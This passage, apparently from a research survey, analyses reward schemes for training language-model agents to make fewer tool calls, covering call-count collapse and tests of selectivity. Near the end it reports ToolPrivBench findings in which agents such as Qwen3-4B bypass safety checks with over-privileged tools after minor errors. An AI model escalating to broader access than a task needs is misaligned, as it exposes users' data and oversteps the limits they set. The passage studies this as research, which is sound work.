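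The table shows their search results for Qwen2.5-7B. PPO is an older algorithm that trains a second network to predict rewards instead of averaging them over a group.

| Training | Natural Questions, accuracy | Searches | HotpotQA, accuracy | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, right answers only | 44.9% | 3.28 | 38.0% | 3.74 |
| PPO with OTC-PO | 44.6% | 1.04 | 38.3% | 1.46 |
| GRPO, right answers only | 39.9% | 1.70 | 34.1% | 2.11 |
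| GRPO with OTC-PO | 44.4% | 0.99 | 36.6% | 1.01 |

The largest like-for-like reduction in tool calls is 68.3%, reported in *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Language Model to Act Efficiently*, the NeurIPS version of the paper. The preprint's abstract gives 73.1%, but that figure compares the new method trained with GRPO to the ordinary agent trained with PPO.

Many of these averages are close to one search per question, as they would be if the model always searched exactly once. Results on other question sets suggest that the model adapted somewhat to the question. The PPO version averaged about 1.1 searches on two sets that mostly ask for single facts and about 1.9 on three sets that require linked facts. On all five, it was more accurate than the ordinary agent, which averaged 3.3 to 4.3 searches. On Natural Questions, the two had similar accuracy but differed in which questions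 they got right. The model trained with PPO and OTC-PO was right on 6.5% of questions that the ordinary agent got wrong, and wrong on 6.9% that the ordinary agent got right.

Wang and colleagues also changed the search prompt to tell the model that it need only call tools when necessary. They didn't test the new prompt with the old reward, so the prompt may explain part of the drop in search calls. They didn't change the prompt in their mathematics experiments, and the number of Python calls still fell by half or more. Qwen2.5-Math-7B went from 2.1 calls per problem to 0.7 on the 2024 AIME with no loss of accuracy, and from 2.1 to 0.8 on the 2025 AIME, where it solved one fewer problem out of 30.

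### Adding accuracy and thrift

In *Act Wisely*, Yan, Tong and colleagues (2026) argue that adding the two rewards does not work well once GRPO normalises the sum, whatever the weight α on the thrift reward. Many developers would probably start with this sum, in which each attempt earns 1 for a right answer, plus α times a thrift reward that is larger when the attempt makes fewer calls. The table shows the advantages for the group of four when every attempt, right or wrong, gets a thrift reward of 1/(*T* + 1) for *T* calls.

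| Attempt | Accuracy only | Thrift added, α = 0.05 | Thrift added, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, no calls | 0.58 | 0.63 | 1.61 |
| Right, one call | 0.58 | 0.57 | −0.23 |
| Right, three calls | 0.58 | 0.54 | −1.15 |
| Wrong, no calls | −1.73 | −1.73 | −0.23 |

With the large weight, a right answer after one call counts the same as a wrong answer with none, and training most strongly discourages the right answer after three calls. This teaches the model to guess on questions it can answer only by making three calls. With the small weight, the gap between no calls and three calls is 0.09, compared with about 2.3 between right and wrong answers. Yan and colleagues say that differences in accuracy overwhelm such a weak incentive to make fewer calls.

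Their conclusion that summed rewards can't curb needless calls is too strong, because it assumes that some attempts in the group are right and some are wrong. If all four are right, two with no calls and two with one call, the accuracy rewards are equal and cancel. The advantages are then 1 for the attempts without calls and −1 for those with one, whether α is 0.05 or 2. A small penalty therefore has little effect on questions the model sometimes gets wrong and its full effect on questions it always gets right, where calls are most likely to be needless. This may be why Zeng and colleagues' small penalty worked.

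Fang and Sun consider the same effect dangerous. They call it sign reversal, because training pushes the model away from right answers merely for using more calls than the group's average. When the numbers of calls barely differ, dividing by a tiny standard deviation also turns those small differences into large updates. Sign reversal can happen with OTC-PO too. In the group of four, its rewards are 1, 0.87, 0.59 and 0, which average 0.61, so the right answer with three calls gets a slightly negative advantage.

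### HDPO, step by step

Yan and colleagues' alternative is Hierarchical Decoupled Policy Optimization (HDPO), which normalises accuracy and thrift separately and combines them afterwards. For each question, training proceeds as follows:

1. Give each attempt 0.9 for a right answer and 0.1 for following the required format, and compute advantages over the whole group.
2. Give each right answer a thrift reward of 1/(*T* + 1), and each wrong answer 0.
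3. Compute thrift advantages among the right answers only. If fewer than two attempts are right, set them all to zero.
4. Combine the two, with a weight of 1 on accuracy and 0.15 on thrift.

The table applies these steps to the group of four, assuming that every attempt follows the format. HDPO actually adds two training losses, but this has the same effect as adding the weighted advantages, apart from a limit on the size of each update.

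| Attempt | Accuracy advantage | Thrift reward | Thrift advantage | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, no calls | 0.58 | 1 | 1.34 | 0.78 |
| Right, one call | 0.58 | 0.5 | −0.27 | 0.54 |
| Right, three calls | 0.58 | 0.25 | −1.07 | 0.42 |
| Wrong, no calls | −1.73 | 0 | 0 | −1.73 |

All three right answers keep a positive advantage, and its size now depends on how many calls they made. Without the restriction in step 3, the wrong attempt's zero would lower the average thrift reward from 0.58 to 0.44, and the attempt with one call would count as thrifty even though it is less thrifty than the average right answer. The restriction also makes accuracy dominate early in training, when few attempts are right, and gives thrift more influence as the model improves.

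A right answer without calls may be a lucky guess, and HDPO then favours the guess over a search that reliably works. Whether the model learns to stop searching depends on how often guessing succeeds. Suppose that half of a large group of attempts make one search and the other half make none. The table gives the rise in the chance of a right answer that a search must bring, in percentage points, before training favours searching. (The OTC-PO column assumes a limit of four calls and a question that the model has once answered unaided.)

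| Chance of a right answer without searching | Thrift added, α = 0.1 | OTC-PO | HDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 40% | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| 80% | 5 | 12 | 9 |

So lucky guesses do little harm under HDPO. Where the model rarely succeeds alone, a search has to add only one point. Both OTC-PO and HDPO penalize a search more on questions the model can usually answer, though neither formula has a term for difficulty. The sum applies the same penalty on every question, which is closer to the value-of-information rule for a tool with a fixed price. Its trade-off is sound if α is small, but it is unclear whether training can pick up so weak a signal.

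### How much of Metis's improvement comes from the reward

Yan and colleagues released Metis, a model trained with HDPO, in April 2026. It is built on Qwen3-VL-8B, which reads images as well as text, and it can run Python, search the web and search by image. The researchers report a tool-use rate of 2%, compared with 98% for ordinary GRPO. They give these figures as an example, without tying them to a particular set of tasks, so the figures may be extreme. They report an overall reduction in tool use of more than 90%.

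The accuracy results are clearer, because they come from models trained on the same data with different thrift weights. A weight of zero gives ordinary GRPO. V* Bench and HRBench contain questions about small details in large images, CharXiv has questions about scientific charts, and MathVista has mathematical questions about pictures.

| Training | V* Bench | HRBench-4K | HRBench-8K | CharXiv | MathVista | Average |
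|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-VL-8B | 86.4 | 78.9 | 74.6 | 46.3 | 76.3 | 72.5 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 88.7 | 81.0 | 79.2 | 51.0 | 76.9 | 75.4 |
| HDPO, weight 0.10 | 88.0 | 83.5 | 81.0 | 52.7 | 77.4 | 76.5 |
| HDPO, weight 0.15 | 91.1 | 83.5 | 82.0 | 54.1 | 78.0 | 77.7 |
| HDPO, weight 0.20 | 87.4 | 82.5 | 80.5 | 51.5 | 77.2 | 75.8 |

When the weight rose from 0.15 to 0.20, scores fell on all five benchmarks, by an average of 1.9 points. Yan and colleagues attribute the drop to the suppression of useful calls. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't include the number of calls at each weight. Even at 0.20, the model scored higher than ordinary GRPO on four of the five benchmarks. The V* Bench scores go down, up and down again as the weight rises, so chance probably explains part of the pattern. Yan and colleagues also appear to have chosen 0.15 using the same benchmarks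 they report, which tends to make the chosen setting look better than it is.

The filtered training data could account for some of the improvement. Before RL, they trained the model to imitate a filtered set of existing tool-use records. They ran the code in every record and discarded records where the code failed or its output didn't match the recorded output. They also removed questions that Qwen3-VL-8B solved without tools in all eight attempts. They then had Gemini 3.1 Pro reject any remaining records with pointless calls, such as rotating an image that was already clear. For RL, they kept about 5,000 questions that the model solved in some but not all of eight attempts.

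HDPO scored 2.4 points higher than ordinary GRPO, which had the same data, so the data can't explain the difference. Ordinary GRPO scored 2.9 points higher than the original model, and that gain must come from the data, the imitation stage and ordinary RL together. By this measure, the thrift reward accounts for a little under half of the total gain in accuracy.

The reward probably accounts for a much larger share of the change in the number of calls. If the 98% comes from the GRPO model in this comparison, that model almost always called tools despite the filtered data and a system prompt telling it not to call them to confirm what it already knows. But HDPO may still depend on the filtering. It can teach the model to make fewer calls only if some attempts succeed with fewer calls than others, and the imitation stage included solutions without tools. Yan and colleagues don't report a run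 of HDPO on unfiltered data, which would settle this.

Metis's most striking gain is on WeMath, where it scored 65.2%, compared with 38.8% for the original model. The comparison of reward weights doesn't include WeMath, so it's unclear how much of that gain came from rewarding fewer tool calls. Search questions made up 36% of the RL data, but none of the 13 benchmarks is a search benchmark. Two worked examples show Metis searching for facts it lacks, but the paper doesn't measure how often it fails to search when it should.

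### Penalties that depend on difficulty

AdaTIR (Fang and Sun, January 2026) makes the penalty for tool calls depend explicitly on a question's difficulty, measured as the share of the group's attempts that fail. It penalizes calls only in correct answers to questions where this share is below 80%. With 16 attempts per question, the penalty applies only to questions the model answers correctly at least four times. The penalty grows with each call, and the first call adds the most.

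They avoid sign reversal by normalising accuracy and thrift separately, as HDPO does, and then capping the thrift adjustment at slightly less than the size of the accuracy advantage. In the group of four, the right answers get advantages of 1.09, 0.44 and 0.06. All three are positive, and the number of calls affects them much more than under HDPO.

The cap is tightest on the easiest questions, even though Fang and Sun want the strictest limits on tool calls there. A right answer's accuracy advantage is 1.73 if four of 16 attempts are right, 0.26 if 15 are right and zero if all are, in which case the thrift adjustment can be at most 0.00009. The model presumably learned to limit its calls on questions it sometimes failed and then did the same on easier ones.

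The 7-billion-parameter model almost stopped calling Python on GSM8K but kept most of its calls on harder problems. On the 2024 AIME, calls fell by 28%, from 2.02 to 1.45 per problem, and accuracy rose from 33.8% to 37.1%. On the 2025 AIME, calls fell by 22% and accuracy hardly changed. On AMC 2023, an easier competition, calls fell by 29% and accuracy dropped by 2.4 points. With Python disabled, the trained model also beat the ordinary model by 4.8 points on the 2024 AIME.

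Errors from calling tools too rarely replaced some of the errors from calling them too often. Fang and Sun sorted each model's failures by cause, leaving out problems that both models failed. On AIME, the share caused by distracting or unexpected tool output fell from 57.7% to 38.2%, while the share caused by not using a tool rose from 8.1% to 26.5%. On GSM8K, the share caused by not using a tool rose from 32.8% to 91.6%. These are shares of each model's failures, so they don't show how many problems each model failed because it didn't call a tool.

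The method had much less effect on search. A 3-billion-parameter model went from 1.00 searches per question to 0.95, and its accuracy rose from 30.0% to 31.3%. Fang and Sun suggest the effect was smaller because they stopped this training early and because questions about facts need a search more often than mathematics problems need code.

They also compare AdaTIR with OTC-PO on a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model. ToRL is ordinary RL with Python and no charge for calls.

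| Method | Call limit | AIME 2024, accuracy | Calls | AIME 2025, accuracy | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToRL | 3 | 23.3% | 2.2 | 23.3% | 2.3 |
| OTC-PO | 3 | 20.0% | 1.1 | 20.0% | 1.1 |
| ToRL | 1 | 26.7% | 0.9 | 26.7% | 1.0 |
| AdaTIR | 1 | 33.3% | 0.5 | 26.7% | 0.7 |

Fang and Sun write that they limited all the methods to one call, but their OTC-PO figures are those that Wang and colleagues published for a limit of three. Lowering the limit from three to one cut ToRL's calls by more than half and raised its accuracy, even though ToRL has no reward for making fewer calls. Fang and Sun's claim that AdaTIR has more than 3.6 times OTC-PO's tool productivity therefore doesn't separate the effect of the reward from that of the limit.

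It is fairer to compare each method with ToRL under the same limit. OTC-PO halved the calls and solved one fewer problem on each AIME. AdaTIR cut calls by 44% and 30%, solving two more problems on the first AIME and the same number on the second. This favours AdaTIR, but only by a few problems out of 60. The two methods may also have started from different versions of the model, since Fang and Sun list the instruction-tuned version and Wang and colleagues list the base version.

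Fang and Sun have better evidence for the cap. When they added the same difficulty-dependent penalty directly to the reward, training broke down after about 1,100 steps, while the capped version stayed stable.

If every attempt in a group uses a tool, the group's failure rate is a poor guide to whether the tool is needed, because it measures only how hard the question is *with* the tool. *Learning When Not to Act* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary training produces very few attempts without calls. Its method therefore disables the tools in at least two of every 16 attempts, which builds a small version of the paired comparison into training. Its penalty for calls shrinks gradually as the share of failed attempts rises, whereas AdaTIR's switches off at 80%.

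With Qwen2.5-7B, this method reduced calls on search questions from 2.87 to 2.08 compared with ordinary GRPO, and the share of exactly right answers rose from 35.5% to 41.2%. On mathematics, accuracy rose from 60.2% to 63.5%, but calls also rose slightly, from 0.96 to 0.99. On GSM8K, the model still ran code about once per problem, although it solves 90% of the problems without tools. This pattern is almost the reverse of AdaTIR's. Chen and colleagues also changed how much weight training gives to words the model was unsure of, so the gains in accuracy may come as much from that change as from the treatment of calls.

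## Whether trained restraint stays selective

A model that makes fewer calls after training may have learned to skip the useless ones, or it may call less on every kind of task. In the earlier example of 100 questions, an agent that cuts its searches from 100 to 40 gets 87 right if it keeps the searches on hard questions, but about 78 if it drops the same number at random.

Accuracy distinguishes selective tool use from no tool use only if the test has enough questions that need a tool. With 95 easy questions and five hard ones, an agent that always searches would get about 91.2 right and one that never searches about 92.3, so an agent that had stopped searching altogether would look like an improvement.

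### Call-count collapse

In call-count collapse, a model stops calling tools entirely during training. Ye and colleagues describe two ways this can happen, the first of which is through the reward. If a right answer earns more when it takes fewer calls, a right answer with no calls earns the most, so a model that sometimes guesses correctly can drift towards guessing every time.

The second route is GRPO's comparison of attempts at the same task. When every attempt makes the same number of calls, the comparison contains no information about whether another call would have helped. This makes collapse hard to reverse. If a model calls a tool in 1% of its attempts, only 7.7% of groups of eight include an attempt with a call.

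Calls can also disappear when training doesn't charge for them. Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *PRIOR*, derive a formula for an idealised form of RL on a single question, with a reward only for right answers. Let *I* be the chance that an attempt uses a tool, *C* the accuracy of attempts that use one, and *D* the accuracy of attempts that don't. Then

rate of change of *I* = *I* × (1 − *I*) × (*C* − *D*).

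Tool use grows only if attempts with tools succeed more often than attempts without them. If each attempt with a tool also incurs a fixed penalty, the same derivation gives *C* − *D* minus the penalty, which is the value-of-information rule again. Idealised training would therefore be selective, except that *I* stops changing once it reaches zero, even where a tool would help. In real training, the same weights handle every question, so discouraging calls where they fail can also discourage them elsewhere.

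Hu and colleagues derived the formula to explain an experiment on how the solutions a model imitates before RL affect its later tool use. They first trained three copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B to imitate solutions that used image zooming and Python. The tool-using solutions contained one call for one copy, two or three for another, and at least four for the third. The copies then went through the same RL, with no penalty for calls.

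| Calls in the imitated solutions | Runs with a call, before RL | Runs with a call, after RL | Final accuracy, tools available | Final accuracy, no tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 67.7% | 75.0% | 67.7% | 67.7% |
| Two or three | 58.5% | 20.8% | 67.7% | 70.6% |
| Four or more | 50.6% | 5.4% | 66.2% | 68.9% |

The third model had almost stopped calling tools, but its accuracy with tools available would barely show this. None of the three models chooses its tool calls well. The first calls tools in three quarters of its runs for no net gain in accuracy, and the third still does 2.7 points worse with tools available than without. To cause that whole loss, the third model's few calls would have to lower accuracy by about 49 points on the questions where it made them. Part of the loss may come from having tools in the prompt, the effect Paturi and colleagues measured.

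Hu and colleagues suspect that training on many-call solutions led to poor judgement because those solutions contained little reasoning before each call, an average of 161 tokens compared with 623 in the one-call set. When they kept only the many-call solutions with the most reasoning, which made up about a quarter of the original text, accuracy after RL rose on all five benchmarks. The number of runs with a call didn't consistently rise, so the gain seems to have come from better calls.

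### Rewarding completeness, precision or both

Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ASTRA*, found that the choice of reward can push the number of calls in either direction. They trained Qwen3 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters on jobs made up of several sub-questions, with tools that return the answers. Their reward combines two quantities:

- *Recall*: sub-questions solved / sub-questions in the job.
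- *Precision*: sub-questions solved / tool calls made.

With recall alone, extra calls cost nothing, and runs grew longer and longer until training broke down. With precision alone, the number of turns dropped sharply, and training again broke down later. An agent that solves one sub-question with one call already has perfect precision, so it has no reason to go on to the second. Training stayed stable when the reward was the harmonic mean of the two, which simplifies to

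reward = 2 × sub-questions solved / (sub-questions in the job + calls).

On a job with four sub-questions, an agent gets a reward of 1 for solving all four in four calls, 0.5 for solving all four in 12 calls, and 0.67 for solving only two in two calls. The reward is therefore higher for leaving the job half-finished after two calls than for completing it in more than eight, even though the user might be better off with the completed job.

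In *ASTRA*, rewarding completeness without penalizing calls led to more and more calls, whereas two of the models in *PRIOR* called less and less. The formula for *I* suggests why. The tools in *ASTRA* supply the answers, so attempts that call them do better, but a small vision model often loses more from a call than it gains.

Tian and colleagues also added irrelevant tools to each training task, some similar to the needed ones and some very different. Models trained without these extra tools did worst, presumably because they never had to turn a tool down. On the BFCL conversations in which a needed function is missing at first, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 39.5% originally, 25.5% after imitation training and 56% after RL. The gain after RL may not reflect learned restraint, because the official scorer skips the turn on which the model should hold back, as Liu and Han pointed out.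 The number of steps per sub-question also hardly changed during RL, from 3.1 to 3.2.

### Gains and harms from cropping images

A more direct way to study selectivity is to separate the calls that help from those that hurt at each stage of training. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, did this for a tool that crops and enlarges part of an image. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had no earlier training with the tool, and Qwen3-VL-8B, which had. The reward counted only right answers. At 21 points, from the start of training to the end, they ran each model on six benchmarks with and without the tool, and split the difference in accuracy into four parts:

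accuracy with tool − accuracy without = call gain + no-call gain − call harm − no-call harm.

*Call gain* is the share of all questions that the model answers incorrectly without the tool but correctly after calling it. *Call harm* is the share that it answers correctly without the tool but incorrectly after calling it. The no-call terms cover answers that change when the tool is available but the model doesn't use it.

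By Ma and colleagues' measure, 70% of the improvement in Qwen2.5-VL and 78% in Qwen3-VL also appeared when the models had no access to the tool. Total harm fell steadily in both models, while call gain levelled off in Qwen2.5-VL and shrank in Qwen3-VL. They conclude that the models learned to avoid being harmed by the tool more than to use it well.

The call gain can shrink even if the model's choices get no worse. Suppose a model fails 40% of questions alone, calls the tool on half of those, and then gets half of them right. The call gain is 10 points. If training halves the failures to 20% and changes nothing else, the gain drops to five points, though the model chooses when to call the tool and uses it as well as before. Ma and colleagues therefore also measured how often a call fixed the answer on questions the model still failed without the tool, and found little improvement.

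Call harm can also fall just because the model makes fewer calls. After Qwen2.5-VL was trained with no access to the tool, it almost stopped calling it, so call harm and call gain both ended close to zero. Adding a bonus of 0.1 for right answers that used the tool raised both. The model did not become much better in either case at telling questions where a call helps from questions where it hurts.

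Missed calls were common among the questions that the trained Qwen2.5-VL still couldn't answer. On three of the benchmarks, the model got 370 questions wrong without the tool both before and after training, and the trained model also got them wrong with the tool available. It made no call on 271 of them. Two of the researchers inspected 100 of these and judged that it should have called the tool on 82. No one tested the model with those calls forced, so it isn't clear how many would have helped. On the other 99 questions, the model called the tool but chose the wrong region in 52 cases, and in another 37 it chose the right region but still answered wrongly.

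### Paying for calls only where they help

In *ToolVision*, Mao, Sun and colleagues (2026) built a model on Qwen3-VL-8B that could use specialised tools to read text, find objects and count them. They too saw calls fall to zero when they rewarded only right answers, even as total reward rose. A bonus for every successful call raised gain and harm together, so they restricted the bonus to questions where a tool had already proved useful.

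Before RL, they ran the model 16 times on each question without tools. If it was right eight times or fewer, they ran it eight more times with optional tools. They gave a question a bonus of 0.5 if at least two of those eight runs were right after using a tool and at most one was right without using any. If exactly one run was right after using a tool, the bonus was 0.2. Questions the model usually solved without tools got no bonus.

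The resulting model scored higher on all nine benchmarks, by up to 18.1 points, than a model trained with a bonus of 0.2 on every question. The uniform bonus also led to more pointless operations, such as showing the same image again. These results favour rewarding tool use only where it helps, though the larger bonus on some questions may have contributed to the difference.

The trained model matched tools to tasks well, but it was less good at deciding whether a particular question needed one. It ran the text-reading tool on 84% of the questions in OCRBench, a test of reading text in images, although the original model already scored 81.9%. Many of those calls must have been on questions that the original model could answer. Mao and colleagues had also fixed the bonuses before RL began, so the bonuses couldn't reflect anything the model learned to do without tools during training.

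### CARE-PO's budget and its charge for missing evidence

CARE-PO, Ye and colleagues' method, also relies on labels made before training. A judge model reads a successful stored run for each task and reduces it to its essential steps. The number of those steps becomes the task's call budget, and the facts the agent had to look up become a checklist of evidence. OTC-PO instead tightens its standard whenever the model finds a right answer with fewer calls.

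Each attempt then earns

reward = *V* × [1 + 0.5 × tanh(*γ*(1 − *u*))],

where *u* = (calls + repeated calls) / budget + (1 − *E*).

*E* is the share of the checklist that appears in the tool results. *V* is 1 for a right answer and at most 0.3 × *E* for a wrong one. An exact repeat counts as both a call and a repetition. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1 and is zero at zero, so a right answer always scores between 0.5 and 1.5. A wrong answer scores at most 0.45, however few calls it took.

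The number *γ* sets how strongly the reward depends on calls. It is 1.5 at low effort, 1 at standard effort and about 0.67 at high effort. During training, a tag in the prompt tells the model which setting applies, and users can later choose low or high effort with the same tag. The table gives the reward for a right answer with a budget of 10 and no repeated calls. (The budgets in training were smaller, from three to five.)

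| Calls | Evidence gathered | Low effort | Standard effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | Half | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | All | 1.32 | 1.23 | 1.16 |
| 10 | All | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 | All | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.84 |

A lucky guess with no calls gets a reward of 1, less than a correct answer backed by five calls, so the reward no longer favors making zero calls. But a model that can answer from memory also gets only 1, so it gets a higher reward for looking up facts it already has. This probably did little harm in training, where the tasks were research questions with at least two facts to look up, but it would encourage unnecessary calls on easier questions.

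Ye and colleagues counter the second route to collapse by adding the successful stored run to each group of eight attempts. If all eight attempts fail without making a call, every reward would normally be zero and the model would learn nothing from them. With the stored run included, each failed attempt gets an advantage of −0.35 and the stored run gets 2.83, so training pushes the model back towards calling.

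CARE-PO was compared with the researchers' own version of OTC-PO on Qwen3.5 models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters. With OTC-PO, the largest model's tool calls collapsed to 0.01 per attempt after step 300. In a longer run of 1,000 steps, the model again stopped calling tools, and its success rate on the training tasks fell too. With CARE-PO, it settled at about three calls per attempt, with fewer than 1% of attempts making none. The collapse under OTC-PO didn't occur in the two smaller models, which trained at a lower learning rate, so it may depend on the training settings as well as the reward.

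It is also unclear which part of CARE-PO prevented the collapse. The researchers tested the penalty for missing evidence only at 9 billion parameters, where removing it raised calls from 3.42 to 4.00 per question. All the extra calls were in wrong answers. They did not report a run without the stored attempts.

### What CARE-PO's models stopped doing

The next table shows the share of correct answers and the average number of calls on GAIA's long research tasks, over three runs. The OTC-PO figures at 27 billion parameters come from a version saved before the collapse.

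| Model | Untrained | OTC-PO | CARE-PO, low effort | CARE-PO, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 27.5%, 8.27 calls | 28.1%, 4.14 calls | 31.9%, 5.01 calls | 31.9%, 7.60 calls |
| 9B | 40.2%, 8.26 calls | 40.6%, 5.01 calls | 39.8%, 3.42 calls | 43.8%, 4.44 calls |
| 27B | 51.3%, 10.66 calls | 52.1%, 5.57 calls | 57.4%, 5.20 calls | 54.7%, 6.12 calls |

CARE-PO reduced calls in every case and raised accuracy in all but one, where the difference was well within chance. High effort was more accurate than low effort only in the 9-billion-parameter model. In the largest model, low effort gave better answers with fewer calls.

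The judge's labels allow a rough measure of selectivity. The judge rated 61% of the untrained 9-billion-parameter model's calls removable, or about 5.0 of its 8.26 calls per question. Low effort removed 4.84 calls per question, 21% of which the judge rated necessary. Training therefore eliminated about 76% of the calls rated removable, but also 32% of those rated necessary. The restraint was clearly selective, since cutting the same number of calls at random would have removed 59% of each.

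More than half of the reduction in calls came from having fewer runs that used all 20 permitted calls. These made up 15.6% of runs in the untrained model, and almost all of them ended in a wrong answer. Low effort cut their share to 1.4%.

GAIA had plenty of such waste to remove. Ye and colleagues also tested the models on four question sets with less of it, where most questions require two linked facts. Training made the 9-billion-parameter model less accurate on all four at both effort settings. On 2Wiki, its accuracy fell from 75.8% to 63.2% at low effort and to 70.4% at high effort. On Bamboogle, whose questions a search engine can't reliably answer directly, it averaged only half a call per question at low effort. Its accuracy works out to 43%, compared with at least 61% for the untrained model.

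The 4- and 27-billion-parameter models had no significant losses under CARE-PO. OTC-PO did much worse at 27 billion parameters. The version saved before the collapse scored 66.8% on 2Wiki, while the untrained model's accuracy works out to about 80%. Testing only on GAIA would not have revealed this loss, because the same version matched the untrained model there with about half the calls.

### One call per problem, easy or hard

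In *Learning When Not to Act*, Chen and colleagues disable the tools in some training attempts and scale the reward of each right answer by

*d* + (1 − *d*) × exp(−extra calls),

where *d* is the share of the group's attempts that fail, and extra calls are those beyond the fewest in any right attempt. If 12 of 16 attempts are right, one extra call cuts the reward to 0.53. If only two are right, it cuts it to 0.92.

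In three models, this method reduced calls by 18% to 25% compared with ordinary GRPO and raised scores by 7% to 10%, averaged over nine benchmarks. The penalty mainly affected search. Removing it raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's calls per question from 1.99 to 3.49 on HotpotQA, but only from 1.03 to 1.06 on the MATH benchmark.

In mathematics, the same 7-billion-parameter model is barely selective after training. The table shows that it runs code about as often on problems it can solve alone as on problems it can't.

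| Problems | Accuracy before training, no tools | Calls after ordinary GRPO | Calls after Chen and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 90.2% | 1.08 | 1.01 |
| MATH | 82.0% | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| MATH500 | 70.6% | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| AIME 2024 | 10.0% | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| AIME 2025 | 10.0% | 0.83 | 0.93 |

The model still made about one call per problem, from school arithmetic to competition mathematics. This is surprising, because a right answer to an easy problem can earn more than twice as much reward without a call as with one. One possible reason is that the attempts with tools disabled also had a prompt forbidding tools, so the model may have learned to work without tools when told to, but not on easy problems under the normal prompt.

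Chen and colleagues say that existing benchmarks concentrate on hard problems, and that measuring needless calls will require problems ranging from easy to hard. Their own mathematics results already cover a wide range of difficulty, and show little sign that the model adjusts its calls to how hard a problem is.

### New tasks, new tools and better tests

The evidence that restraint carries over to new tasks is mixed. Qian and colleagues' models made fewer calls on two sets of questions absent from their training data, with no loss of accuracy in the results for Llama-3.1-8B. CARE-PO worked well on GAIA at all three model sizes but reduced the 9-billion-parameter model's accuracy on simpler questions. Those questions weren't very new to the model, because CARE-PO's training tasks came partly from the training sets of three of the four benchmarks.

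There is much less evidence about new tools. CARE-PO's tests used the same four tools as its training. *ASTRA*'s models did better on benchmarks with unfamiliar tools, but Tian and colleagues measured success, not whether the models skipped useless calls. None of these studies trained a model to hold back with one tool and then tested its judgement with another.

A good test of selectivity would repeat Wu and colleagues' three conditions (no tool, tool required, tool optional) several times each on the trained model, because training often changes what a model can do without the tool. It would then measure how often the model calls the tool on tasks where it helps and on tasks where it doesn't, and compare both rates with those of the untrained model. If the trained model is selective, its call rate should fall much more on tasks where the tool doesn't help. Detecting a drop from 90% to 80%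 in the call rate on tasks where the tool helps could take around 200 such tasks, more than the 165 in GAIA's whole validation set.

Researchers could also change the value of a call while keeping the question the same. They could put the missing fact in the prompt, or tell the model that the search index is several years old when the question is about this week. A selective model should search less in both cases, and search more again when the fact is removed and the index is current. A model that has only learned to make fewer calls would probably search at about the same low rate in every case. Repeating the test with a tool left out of training would show whether the model is also selective with new tools or just calls them less often.

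## Choosing tools with more permission than the task needs

An agent can make only one call and still choose the wrong tool. Suppose a user asks what is on their calendar for Thursday, and the agent has one tool that reads the calendar and another that reads the user's whole workspace, including email and files. Either tool answers the question in one call, so counting calls doesn't distinguish them. But the second tool also brings private messages into the conversation, and one of them may contain a malicious instruction that the agent then follows.

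The rule against using the second tool is older than AI agents. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out the principle of *least privilege*, that every program and user should operate "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". A privilege is anything the system lets a program do, such as reading a file or changing another user's record. Coding agents usually start with more privileges than the job needs. An installed agent inherits the user's access to files, credentials and the network, according to *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026).

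A measure of a call's value can count extra access as a cost. Suppose one call in 2,000 goes wrong, and a mistake costs $2 with the calendar tool and $200 with the workspace tool. The workspace tool then costs about 10 cents more per call on average, which is ten times the price of a web search.

### ToolPrivBench

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, June 2026) introduced ToolPrivBench to measure how often agents use broader tools than they need. Its 544 simulated scenarios cover eight fields, including databases, education and healthcare. Each scenario has a request, three narrow tools and three broad ones, and any of the six can complete the task alone. Two models and two human reviewers checked this, because using a broad tool would be reasonable if the narrow ones couldn't do the job.

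In one scenario, a user wants to enrol a student in a biology course. The narrow tools include an adviser's enrolment form and the registrar's system, while the broad ones include an administrator's tool that enrols the student without the usual checks. The first call to each narrow tool returns a temporary error, but a second call to the same tool works. The broad tools work on the first call. The agent has five turns.

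Yang and colleagues use two measures:

- *Over-Privileged Tool Use Rate (OPUR)*: the share of scenarios in which the agent uses a broad tool before it has tried all three narrow ones.
- *Pre-Escalation Exploration Depth (PED)*: the number of different narrow tools the agent tries before its first broad one.

In the enrolment scenario, Qwen3-4B called the adviser's form, got a message that the gateway was momentarily unreachable, and forced the entry through. That run counts towards OPUR, with a PED of 1.

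Of the eleven models, Qwen3-8B had the highest OPUR (64.9%), followed by Llama-3.1-8B (55.9%). Six models were above 30%, including the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, and only GLM-5, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were below 10%. The kind of access also mattered. Qwen3-8B used a broad tool in 87.1% of the scenarios where doing so bypassed a safety check, but in only 37.4% of those where it meant acting on more people or systems than the user had asked for.

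Errors greatly increased the use of broad tools. In 5 scenarios, GPT-5.2 chose a broad tool first. In 13 it did so after one narrow tool had failed, and in 35 after two had failed. Dividing each count by the largest number of runs that could have remained at that point gives minimum rates of 0.9%, 2.4% and 6.7%. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) reran the benchmark in October and also tested three small models without the errors. Qwen3-8B used a broad tool in 8.1% of scenarios when every tool worked, and its OPUR with the errors was 56.6%.

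### When giving up on narrow tools makes sense

Yang and colleagues suggest that repeated failures erode an agent's confidence in the narrow tools. Some loss of confidence is reasonable, because two failures may have a common cause. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an outage has taken down all three narrow tools, and that otherwise each has an independent 30% chance of failing. Before the agent tries anything, a given narrow tool has a 56% chance of working. After two have failed, the probability of an outage is

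0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.3) ≈ 0.74,

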